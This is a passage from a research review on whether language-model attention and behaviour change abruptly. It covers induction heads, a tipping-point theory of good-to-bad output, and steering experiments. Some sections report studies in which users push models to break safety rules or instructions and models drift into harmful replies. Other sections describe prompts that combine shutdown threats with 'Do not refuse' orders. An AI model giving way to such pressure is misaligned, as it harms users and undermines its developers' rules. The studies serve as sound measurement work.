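| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |
| 32 random other heads | 0.85 |

Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but still rose with context, whereas without the previous-token heads it stopped improving. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar dependence with other artificial sequences. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

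Induction heads matter for ordinary text too, though not equally in every model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers, one reached that depth by duplicating layers during training, and one applied a block of layers twice. The last two models predicted early tokens worse than the ordinary one but gained more from additional context. Switching off their strongest induction heads also hurt their performance more. Models trained on the same data may therefore reach a turning point at different context lengths.

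### Where the grid comes from

The hidden states resemble the grid for a related reason. In the reproduction, the grid remained visible in the plot when the 32 strongest induction heads were switched off, but it disappeared without the previous-token heads. A previous-token head mixes each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid because the sequence is a random walk. Each word's state, averaged over many visits, therefore contains a little of all its neighbours' states.

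In a toy model with 16 random vectors, adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each vector just once is enough to make a clear grid appear in the plot. Before this mixing, all pairs of vectors are about equally far apart. If each vector starts with length 1, then for words away from the edges of a large grid, the squared distance after mixing is about 1.5 between neighbours and 2.5 between distant words. Neighbours are therefore about 23% closer than distant words.

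The grid could thus be a by-product of copying rather than how the model solves the task. Park and colleagues found some evidence that it is not purely a by-product. They changed a word's hidden state so that its position along the two main directions matched that of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. These directions therefore affect the output, but they might do so because they carry information about particular neighbours, not because the model uses a map of the whole grid.

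Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same geometry in three Gemma 3 models and in OLMo-2-13B. With 16 words on a line, however, the hidden states of OLMo-2-13B quickly came to mirror the line but lost this structure later in the context. A long context therefore doesn't ensure that a model reaches a low energy and stays there.

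The models also had trouble using the structure. They usually predicted a valid next word if the walk was at the start of their own reply, but struggled if it was in the user's message, although the geometry was equally good in both cases. In another test, they had to apply a rule such as "two steps down the grid" after seeing a few examples. They succeeded about 40% of the time on the small grid, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call the learned structure largely "inert".

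### Gradual convergence and the puzzle of timing

Two members of Park's team later developed a theory in which the grid emerges without a threshold. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, assume that every attention pattern is a mixture of four types, in which a word attends to earlier copies of itself, to its neighbours on the graph, to all words in proportion to their frequency, or to the first token. They prove that, within a layer, the hidden states of each word approach a common limit. The bound on their distance from that limit shrinks like 1/√k at the *k*-th token, so it halves when the context becomes four times as long. Over many layers, differences between neighbours fade faster than broad differences across the graph, which leaves the grid. In this theory, energy falls as a result of this process and does not cause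 it.

A test with errors in the prompt also showed gradual change. Yang and colleagues let 1% of the steps in the walk jump to a random word. As the context grew, invalid steps gradually disappeared from Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, even though they continued to appear in the prompt.

The theory takes the attention patterns as given and fixes the proportions of the four types, so the hidden states can reorganise while the rule that governs attention stays the same. Yang and colleagues report that the four types account for over 70% of attention in real models. This supports the assumption but does not show whether the proportions shift at the turning point.

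It remains unclear why the grid appears late when previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, a puzzle also noted in the reproduction. Better averaging cannot fully explain the delay, since Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens. The induction heads pose a similar problem. In a 16-word grid, the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current word make up about a sixteenth of the context at any length. If they score 3 higher than the other tokens, the formula for relevant text gives them 57% of the head's attention after both 100 and 1,000 words. Unless the score gap grows, the late improvement must come from computation after the attention weights are set.

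### Which studies looked at attention

Attention patterns recorded during the walk could answer this question, but the studies mostly measured other things.

| Study | Control parameter | Main measurements | Use of attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Context length, graph size | Hidden states, outputs | None reported |
| *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* | Context length | Hidden states, outputs | To identify heads |
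| Yang and colleagues | Context length | Hidden states, outputs | To check the four assumed types |
| Lepori and colleagues | Context length | Hidden states, outputs | None reported |
| Kapl and colleagues | Context length, number of examples | Outputs | To identify heads |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Number of examples, steering | Outputs | None reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Number of repetitions | Hidden states, outputs | None reported |
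| Li and colleagues | Distance in the question | Outputs | None reported |

The reproduction identified its heads on a separate text, a random sequence of 32 tokens repeated once. This test shows which heads can copy, but not how their attention changes over 1,000 words of a random walk. Hu and colleagues did track the output of each layer's attention but, like Bae's first study of paradoxes, not the attention pattern itself.

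### What would distinguish updating from a transition

The simplest check is to plot the log-odds for single prompts. If the model updates steadily, the plot should be a straight line, or one that flattens gently if later examples count for less. A sudden reorganisation should add a jump or a corner, so that one more example has a much larger effect near the midpoint than before or after it. Different starting odds should shift the curve without making it steeper. The order of independent examples should not affect the final odds, although a bias towards recent text could make order matter even without a transition.

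Sharpening with prompt length is less decisive here than for a single attention head. Suppose a prompt contains *n* examples, of which a share *x* supports rule A and the rest support rule B. The starting odds are even, and each example multiplies or divides the odds of A by ten. These odds are then

10^(n(2x − 1)).

To raise the probability of A from 10% to 90%, *x* must increase by 0.95/n, which is about ten percentage points with ten examples and a tenth of a percentage point with a thousand. As n approaches infinity, the probability jumps at *x* = 1/2, as in the system with two valleys. Steady updating can therefore meet the strict definition of a first-order transition in the model's output. If later examples count for less, the required increase shrinks more slowly as n grows. With α = 0.5, a prompt a hundred times longer would make the required increase only ten times smaller.

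The response of a softmax head with fixed score gaps to the share of relevant tokens does not sharpen as the prompt gets longer. An experiment with mixed examples should therefore record attention weights, the scores they are computed from and output probabilities at several prompt lengths. If only the outputs sharpen, the model is adding up evidence without any abrupt change in where its heads attend. If the weights sharpen too, the scores would show which gaps between tokens had changed.

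## Do conversations and generated text tip suddenly?

A model's output can switch abruptly partway through a text or conversation, but nobody has shown that its attention patterns switch at the same moment. In the most detailed theory of such tipping, attention changes gradually, and the output flips only because the model picks whichever option scores highest. Experiments on long conversations have found sharp breaks in behaviour, but the measurements were often too far apart to show how sharp the breaks were.

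### How generated text can tip

A model adds each token it writes to the text it reads before choosing the next one, so its own output acts as a control parameter that keeps increasing. Johnson and Huo (2026) argue in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* that this can tip a reply from good content to bad. They group pieces of text by the idea they express and represent each group by one vector. For a prompt about the shape of the Earth, A stands for the neutral prompt, B for good answers such as "Round", and D for bad answers such as "Flat".

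Their simplest model is a single attention head in which the query, key and value are all the token's own vector. Suppose the prompt is A and the model has written n copies of B. The latest token is a B, so its score is A·B with the prompt and B·B with each copy, where the dot stands for the dot product. The prompt's share of the attention is

a = e^(A·B) / (e^(A·B) + n·e^(B·B)),

and the head's output is the mixture c = aA + (1 − a)B. The model writes B next if c·B is larger than c·D, and D otherwise. D therefore wins when

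(1 − a)(B·D − B·B) > a(A·B − A·D).

The right side is the prompt's preference for B, and the left side is the preference of the accumulated Bs for D. Solving for n gives the number of Bs before the tip,

n* = (A·B − A·D)e^(A·B) / ((B·D − B·B)e^(B·B)),

rounded up to a whole number. A delayed tip requires the prompt to match B better than D, and B to match D better than it matches itself. The second condition sounds impossible, but it can hold if D is a longer vector than B.

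*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives a small example with the vectors A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). Each vector also has a third entry, which is zero and omitted here. The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. The formula gives 2.65, so the model should write three Bs and then switch to D. The table shows each step of the calculation.

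| Bs written so far | Prompt's share of attention | Score of B minus score of D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.143 | B |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.037 | B |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.009 | B |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.004 | D |

Once the model writes its first D, that D is the latest token, and it matches other Ds best. D's lead grows from 0.004 to 0.085, and the model keeps writing D.

Other text in the conversation can change when the model tips. In another example, Johnson and Huo insert two extra tokens that lean towards D, and the model tips after a single B. If the extra tokens point the opposite way, the same formula gives a tip after four Bs.

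### What flips

In the table, the prompt's share of attention falls along a smooth curve, by less at each step, and the output flips when that share drops below 0.21. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), an early statement of the theory, instead describes attention as spreading so thin that it "suddenly snaps". The flip does have a small effect on the next row of the attention pattern, because that row's query is now a D instead of a B. The prompt's share falls to 12%, compared with 15% if the model had written a fourth B.

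The jump comes from choosing the highest score. The scores change smoothly, but the choice switches as soon as one score overtakes another, as it did when models switched from "walk" to "drive". Random sampling removes the jump. With scores this close and a sampling temperature of 0.01, the probability of D would be 3% after one B, 29% after two, 59% after three and 75% after four. This is a crossover by the strict definition, and it doesn't sharpen as the text gets longer.

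Johnson and Huo (2026) call the gap between the two scores an order parameter in a later paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. The gap shows which side of the boundary the model is on, but it passes through zero gradually. The lasting change comes from feedback, since each D makes another D more likely. This could produce two stable kinds of text, which would be more interesting than the flip itself. But the feedback acts through the text the model has written, and attention can follow the same smooth rule throughout.

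Adding the other parts of a transformer changes when the model tips. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the formula to many layers, and the critical share of the prompt stays the same at every depth. In the example above, though, adding the head's output to the existing hidden state, as real transformers do, halves the prompt's share, so the model would tip after one B instead of three. Normalising the vectors largely cancels this effect. When Johnson and Huo put similar vectors through a full transformer layer with random weights, the output tipped at about the fifth step, compared with the fourth for the bare head.

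### Tests on small models

Johnson and Huo tested the theory on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The prompts asked whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, with a question about the capital of France as a control. For each prompt, they wrote six good and six bad phrases and averaged the hidden states of each set in the second-to-last layer to get B and D. They then predicted whether bad content would appear immediately or after a delay.

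To check the results against actual text, each model generated 300 tokens per prompt, 704 sentences in all. A language model labelled each sentence as good or bad, and human labels agreed. Excluding the control, this check matched the classification from hidden states in 16 of 18 cases, while always answering "immediate" would have been right in 13. Both errors involved negation, because sentences such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" share most of their words and have similar vectors. "Bad" also included off-topic or incoherent text, which small models often produce, so an early bad sentence does not necessarily mean that the output had turned harmful.

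Huo and Johnson later added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. This figure is less convincing than it looks because, for immediate tips, the prediction and the outcome are nearly the same measurement. The method predicts an immediate tip if the hidden state after one generated token is closer to D than to B, and it records an immediate tip under the same condition.

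None of these scores tests the theory's most distinctive claim, its prediction of exactly how many good outputs come before a tip. An early version of the main paper estimated this number, n*, for real models, but only after rescaling all the vectors to the same length. With equal lengths, B always matches itself at least as well as it matches D, so writing more Bs can never cause a tip. The later papers keep the original lengths.

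The tests also don't show what attention does when the output tips. Huo and Johnson measured the row entropy of GPT-2's attention on 360 prompts, but only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Measuring it at every generated token would show whether attention changes gradually, as the theory implies, or suddenly.

### Breaking an instruction in mid-conversation

*From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory study, looked for sudden changes in 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14 of them, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't". In the other 12, the user tried to get the model to break its safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the study classifies 20 of these breaks as sharp. Breaks were most common around turn 10.

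The study recorded hidden states in all 80 layers, but only at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A smooth change over three turns could therefore fall between two snapshots and look the same as a jump within one reply. The snapshots can still rule out a slow drift over 15 or 20 turns in individual dialogues, where averaging can't hide a jump.

The measure is all-or-nothing, because a single contraction breaks the rule. If replies have 20 places where a contraction would fit, and the model goes from using one in 0.5% of those places to using one in 10%, the share of replies that break the rule jumps from about 10% to 88%.

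The study found no rise in variance before the breaks, though physicists would expect one near a critical point. But a dialogue that broke around turn 10 had only one earlier snapshot, at turn 5, so a brief rise just before the break would have gone unnoticed. The missing signal is weak evidence against a critical point, and it doesn't count against other kinds of abrupt change.

The study also reports that two layers were enough to predict with 85.7% accuracy whether a dialogue would break. All 12 safety dialogues broke, so this figure probably refers to the 14 contraction dialogues, where it would mean 12 correct predictions. Always predicting a break would get nine of the 14 right. There are 3,160 possible pairs of layers, so a good result for the best pair is not surprising.

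The hidden states also moved in a similar direction whichever kind of instruction the model broke. The study suggests that this direction is a general internal sign of disobedience, but conversation length is a simpler explanation. In dialogues where the model stops obeying, the obedient replies come early and the disobedient ones late, so the direction from obedient to disobedient replies also points from short conversations to long ones. Comparing obedient and disobedient replies at the same turn would separate the effect of disobedience from that of length.

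### Feedback and finer steps

Feedback could make a dialogue change suddenly even if the model responds smoothly to its context. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, but an 80% chance once it has done so. In a typical dialogue, it would follow the rule for many turns, break it, and then break it in most later replies. The first violation would come at widely different turns in different dialogues, though, so a cluster around turn 10 would need another explanation, such as a change in the user's messages at that point.

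Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, removed this feedback by writing the earlier replies themselves. In one test, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA", but the conversation already contained 1 to 50 replies in the model's name that said "EU". They tested 12 reply counts, closely spaced at the low end, and recorded how often each of 13 models still followed the instruction.

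The switching point varied widely by model and task. For fixed phrases like these, some models followed the instruction at most half the time after a single contrary reply, while Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95% of the time after 50. Llama 3.1 70B, the model in *From Drift to Snap*, fell to half at 50 replies for fixed phrases, but at 16 when the task was to write full answers in a certain language or style. Turn 10 is therefore not a fixed switching point, even for this model.

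The change was sharper for fixed phrases and more gradual for full answers. Camassa and Shiller suggest that induction heads can copy a repeated phrase directly, whereas varied text gives them less to copy. Their follow-up test on three models supports the second point, since varied answers held up better even when unrelated to the question, but they did not measure attention. The gradual curves are also averages, which can hide abrupt switches in single conversations.

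The content of the instructions also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as saying that the Earth is round, but only 6% of those that contradicted it. This fits the belief-updating account, in which the switching point depends on the starting odds.

Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from real conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was harmful strongly predicted whether the next reply would be harmful (an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no effect), while the length of the conversation did not (1.04). They interpret this as support for their theory and as evidence against explanations in which a model degrades as a conversation gets longer. But the result would be similar if the model updated steadily on earlier content, or if the conversations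 had differed from the start. The analysis doesn't measure how suddenly any conversation changed.

### Five levels of pressure

Other experiments vary the instruction instead of the number of turns. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models tasks that required them to recognise an unanswerable question, ask for clarification or find an error. Eight of them did much worse when the prompt combined a threat to shut them down with an order such as "Do not refuse". The threat alone had almost no effect, but the order also lowered scores when it accompanied a harmless message.

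A follow-up to Kumar's experiment applied the pressure gradually, in 5,470 evaluations of eight models. The main questions were about invented places, so the right response was to decline to answer.

| Level | Instruction, in brief | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pressure | 87.6% |
| 2 | Try to answer even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| 3 | Answer directly and never admit ignorance | 64.7% |
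| 4 | Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% |
| 5 | Models that refuse face shutdown | 51.5% |

The largest drop, 26 percentage points, came between levels 2 and 3, and the follow-up describes it as a binary threshold. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. From level 1 to level 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100%, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 98% to 31%.

Questions about invented drugs, legal cases and hardware produced a similar drop of 21.5 points between levels 2 and 3. But the threat at level 5 caused a second, larger drop, from 70.5% to 44.8%. So the number of apparent thresholds depends on the subject. These figures are less certain, because there were only 360 evaluations and the two scoring methods barely agreed beyond chance.

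Building up to the invented question over several turns made almost no difference. A model at level 4 responded correctly to it 54.3% of the time after answering three ordinary factual questions, and 53.7% of the time without them. This is good evidence that a few harmless answers don't reduce a model's caution in this task, but it is weak evidence about conversations of 10 or 50 turns, or ones in which the model has already broken a rule. The content of the earlier turns did matter in other versions. Three real geography questions raised the score to 72.2%, while three real medical questions before an invented medical one lowered it.

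An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the eight models, designed and ran the follow-up. The main scoring for the geography questions used fixed text patterns, which limits the risk of bias. The follow-up had no access to the models' internal states, so its threshold describes only their behaviour.

### Can a new rule be a point on a scale?

The five levels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined, so nobody can say whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the prohibition counts as a step five times as large as the others, the abrupt change becomes a gradual one. Temperature doesn't have this problem, because a thermometer measures each step independently of what the water does.

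Level 3 also forbids a model to admit ignorance, which the first two levels allow, so a model that obeys will change its answer at level 3. The same was true of the test that asked whether a number was larger than 42. Kumar's earlier result supports this reading, since the order not to refuse mattered far more than the threat. Developers can search their prompts for such an order, so the difference in kind is useful to know about, but it is evidence for two regimes and not for a steep response to a gradual change.

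A prohibition can still be the end point of a real scale. For example, the instruction could allow a model to decline at most *x* of 20 questions about invented places, with *x* running from 20 down to 0. A model that followed the instruction would decline gradually fewer questions as *x* fell, so a sudden collapse at some intermediate value would need another explanation. If the model's behavior changed only when *x* reached 0, the change would be a response to the outright ban, and the limits would not form a real scale for the model.

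## Does a change in attention cause a change in behaviour?

A change in attention sometimes changes what a model writes and sometimes has almost no effect. The attention weights are only one factor in a head's output, and later layers may not use that output. Researchers can test this causal link by altering a model's internal activity and observing its answers. However, most of these experiments compare only two conditions, so they don't show whether an abrupt change in attention would cause an abrupt change in behaviour.

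### Weights and values

A head's output for a token is a sum in which every visible token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that studies of the weights alone ignore the second factor. With two tokens, the weights are w and 1 − w, so

output = w·v₁ + (1 − w)·v₂ = v₂ + w(v₁ − v₂).

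If attention is split between two tokens and 0.8 of it moves from one to the other, the output changes by 0.8 times the difference between their value vectors. Suppose the tokens are a marker at the start of the text and a comma, with value vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the marker's share of the attention rises from 10% to 90%. The output moves from (0.01, 0.09) to (0.09, 0.01), a distance of only 0.11. If both value vectors were 30 times as long, the same shift would move the output by 3.4, but the attention graph would look the same.

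The effect of a change in attention also depends on which token loses attention. If a content word has a long value vector and the start marker has a very short one, raising the marker's share from 90% to 99% by taking attention from the word hardly alters the attention pattern, but it cuts the word's contribution to a tenth.

Trained models do have short value vectors where attention is high. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more attention a separator marker received, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five open models, an attention sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head.

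Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution as

attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them.

These contributions sum to one, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first, and weights combined with direction explained 83%. For the first token, weights alone explained 8%. When Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from the calculation in four models, raw attention weights were the worst of four measures at identifying which tokens mattered.

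They also found that a sink's value vector points slightly against those of other tokens, and that setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting text. A head's output can therefore be smallest when the sink has most, but not all, of the attention. In a simplified example where the sink's value is −0.2 and every other token's value is 1, the output is zero when the sink has about 83% of the attention and −0.2 when it has all of it.

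Pender's measures for logical prompts, such as curvature and row entropy, use only the attention weights. Even a real jump in these measures could therefore leave the heads' outputs almost unchanged.

### A dispute from 2019

Researchers argued about this before transformers dominated the field. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer added on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should match other measures of each word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They found that neither was consistently true. For one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

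The two-token formula suggests a reason. An LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so the vectors that attention averages may be too similar for moving weight between them to change much. The results fit this explanation. For negative film reviews, the correlation between attention and a standard measure of importance was 0.37 with the LSTM but 0.65 with a network that processed each word separately.

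Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. They argued that a fair alternative would be a whole trained model that attends differently and still predicts well. They also found that on two sets of news articles, models with perfectly even attention did about as well as the originals, so these tasks couldn't settle the question.

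In another test, they used attention weights from trained models to guide a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On detecting diabetes in medical records, the network scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a second model trained to attend differently, and 0.40 with uniform weights. But on another medical task, the second model's weights worked as well as the original ones. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and reached an intermediate conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

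Both sides accepted that different attention patterns can occur with the same prediction. How often this happens in a transformer is a separate question, because a transformer has many attention layers and each uses the output of earlier ones.

### Replaying and freezing attention

Newer experiments intervene inside the model. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an internal quantity from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes. They can copy attention patterns and value vectors separately, as *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) does, to find out which of them changes the answer.

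*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a change in attention can change behaviour. The experiment transfers the outputs of certain attention layers between a persuasive prompt and an anonymised version of it, which shifts the model's answer. It then tests a small group of later "decision heads" in two ways. *Replay* inserts only these heads' changed attention patterns into an otherwise untouched run. *Freezing* keeps the transfer but holds the heads' patterns at their values from before it. Replay reproduced a substantial part of the shift and freezing removed a substantial part, so the change in these heads' attention caused much of the change in the answer.

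The total amount of attention is a much poorer guide to behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected behaviour, and it was not the one that received the most attention. But the attention figures are averages over all the heads in one layer, which could hide a few heads that mattered, like those in the persuasion experiment.

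Attention patterns also don't show what information a head reads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the hidden state of that "a". The later head tends to link things that don't belong together, such as a country and a city elsewhere. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 87% to 8%. On an attention graph, this would look like a large reorganisation around a meaningless word.

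Another head in the same model attended strongly to the first part of a year only for the years 1000 to 1986. These prompts form an ordered series, and the head's attention changes partway through it. Luger and colleagues don't report whether the model's output changes at the same year, so we don't know whether the change in attention affects behaviour.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

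Researchers often conclude that a head performs a task when switching it off harms performance and its output contains information about the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether such heads carry the task itself, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. If a head's output represents "add", moving that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

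Qwen's heads for clock times looked like good candidates.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch off the five most important heads | Log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 for other kinds of question |
| Read the kind of question from the outputs of selected heads | 77% to 91% accuracy across Qwen's tasks |
| Switch off the leading head, then restore its output while the model reads the prompt | Repairs 82% of the damage |
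| Move that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | Log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rises by 1.21 |
| Control: move the output between prompts that ask for the same operation | Log-probability rises by 1.34 |

A rise of 1.21 makes the answer about 3.4 times as likely, but the control, which used the same operation in both prompts, made it 3.8 times as likely. The head's output had carried general context from one prompt to the other, not the instruction to add.

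In Quirke's representative results, no head or group of heads that passed the first three tests successfully transferred its operation. In some cases the transfer had almost no effect, and in others the controls changed the answer as much as the transfer did. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

The head transfers may have failed because the method wasn't sensitive enough, so the failures don't prove that the heads carry no instruction. All the transfers had to override an explicit request. A task vector already known to work raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Still, even if a head's attention changes under logical prompts and switching it off harms logical answers, the head may not carry the logic.

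### Early commitment to an answer

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, argues that some attention heads sustain a decision until the model produces its output. Jacopin uses the term *prolepsis* when a model commits to an answer in its early layers, specific attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it. The evidence comes from rhyming in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and from rhyming and factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers).

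To study rhyming, Jacopin used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to particular rhymes. The main example was a poem whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and added one for "around". At the last token of the prompt, this raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but at every other position it had almost no effect.

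Jacopin then looked for heads whose attention changed under this kind of intervention. In Gemma, the largest change was in head 5 of layer 21, whose attention to the site of the intervention fell from 32% to 27%. Other heads attended to the site slightly more. In Llama, a different head changed most for each rhyme. As the intervention grew stronger, attention shifted roughly in proportion and then levelled off, with no threshold. A phase transition in attention would have shown a jump, though the Gemma curve comes from a single prompt.

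The experiment doesn't establish that these heads carry the decision. Jacopin chose them because their attention changed, but did not freeze their attention patterns to see whether the rhyme changed back. A correction from July 2026 also identifies the effective site as the final prompt token, where the model predicts the next word. A feature added there can reach the output without any head moving it. The attention measurement in Gemma used an earlier position, 23, but the intervention on the "about" poem worked only at position 31. If the poem was the same, the measured shift in attention came with almost no change in the output.

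Jacopin tested whether the commitment was irrevocable by adding a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength of the "around" feature. The probability of "around" rose from 0.46 to 0.51. The attention of the layer 21 head did not change, but it could not have responded, because layer 21 runs before layer 23. The intervention also kept adding "around" in layers 22 to 25, which may have sustained that answer as much as the model itself did.

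The results for factual recall also have more than one possible explanation. Replacing the hidden states of a sentence's subject with those of a different subject changed 22.5% of Llama's predictions when done in the first four layers and none of 596 when done in the last four. The model may have already computed its answer by the last four layers, or attention may have already copied the subject's information to the final token, where the replacement would not affect it.

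### The "fold" in GPT-2

A stronger claim of abruptness comes from an experiment posted online by someone with no machine learning background, who built it in about a week with AI assistants. It concerns the full stop in "The temperature was 98.", which could be a decimal point or the end of a sentence. GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.883 to a digit coming next.

The experimenter took four texts in which the full stop ended a sentence and four in which it was a decimal point, and calculated the average difference between their hidden states. This difference is a single direction in the 768-dimensional hidden state, and the experimenter added multiples of it at layer 3. The probability of a digit was still 0.878 at strength 20, but 0.001 at strength 30. None of 100 random directions of the same strength had a comparable effect.

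The strength needed to halve the probability varied between prompts.

| Prompt | Strength needed | Initial probability of a digit |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature was 98. | 26 | 0.88 |
| She scored 42. | 13 | 0.78 |
| He measured exactly 3. | 28 | 0.68 |
| The price was 7. | 30 | 0.64 |
| The ratio was about 1. | 29 | 0.59 |
| The value of pi is approximately 3. | 24 | 0.41 |

A high initial probability did not make a prompt harder to flip. The experimenter also pushed the 12 heads of layer 2 one at a time, and head 1 had the largest effect on five of the six prompts. Pushing a head changes its output but not its attention pattern, so this result shows where a push is effective, not whether the head's attention switches. The experimenter reported no attention patterns.

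Simple saturation, the effect described earlier in which a steady change in scores looks like a jump in probability, doesn't fit the numbers. The log-odds of a digit were 2.0 both without a push and at strength 20, but −6.9 at strength 30. If they had fallen at a constant rate, the probability at strength 20 would have been about 2%, not 88%.

The experimenter replied using the raw scores before the final softmax. The gap between the top-scoring digit and the top-scoring sentence-ending token changed by about 0.01 per unit of strength up to a strength of 19. Between 20 and 25 it changed about 70 times as fast, and then the change slowed again.

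This reply is good but incomplete, because the top-scoring token can change. Suppose the push raises the score of one sentence-ending token by a steady 1.2 per unit relative to the digits, and this token starts far behind the others. The gap stays flat until the token overtakes them and then changes quickly, although no score has accelerated. Such a token would reproduce all three reported probabilities, but its starting probability would have to be below one in a trillion, which seems too low for an ordinary sentence ending. The later slowdown would also need a separate cause. The network's internal response therefore probably does become steeper, and plotting each token's score separately would show whether it does.

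Even so, a steep response is not the discontinuity that the experimenter describes. The term "fold" comes from catastrophe theory, the mathematical study of sudden changes in smooth systems. Just before a fold, two stable states are possible at the same setting. At the fold, one disappears and the system drops into the other. GPT-2 has only one output for any given hidden state, so two states cannot coexist in this way. The experimenter acknowledges that the classical theorem doesn't apply exactly. Pushing from a sentence ending towards a decimal took about four times as much strength as the reverse, but the two measurements used different prompts, so the difference is not hysteresis. The experimenter found similar behaviour in Pythia-160M.

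### Why a push differs from a prompt

A push of strength 25 may move the hidden state to a point that no text would produce, so a sharp change there is weak evidence of what happens when a user edits a prompt. A new prompt also changes the hidden states of many tokens at every layer, while the push directly changes only one token's hidden state at one layer.

The experimenter's best answer is a gentler intervention at layer 5, which replaced only the component of the hidden state along the chosen direction. This changed the length of the state by about 0.1%, and the probability of a digit fell from 0.883 to 0.002, so the push doesn't need to be large. But combining one component from one text with the rest from another may still create a state that no prompt produces.

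*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that such mixtures can mislead, and its result concerns attention directly. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and a head's attention score equals the first. Changing the prompt adds (0, 1) to the state, which leaves the score unchanged. Now suppose an experimenter transfers only the part of this change along the direction (1, 1). That part is (0.5, 0.5), so the intervention raises the score by 0.5 even though the full change does not affect the score. The theorem covers directions found by training, which can exploit this effect, but the arithmetic is the same for a direction found by averaging.

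Steering and prompting can also have similar effects. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, steering and extra examples both shifted the log-odds smoothly, and one formula described both. To compare the two for GPT-2's full stop, an experimenter could place a list of measurements before the sentence and gradually raise the share that have decimals. If the probability of a digit and some head's attention pattern both changed sharply at the same share, applying the pattern from after the change to a prompt from before it would show whether the attention caused the change in probability.

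## Which findings have been replicated, and what should a replication test?

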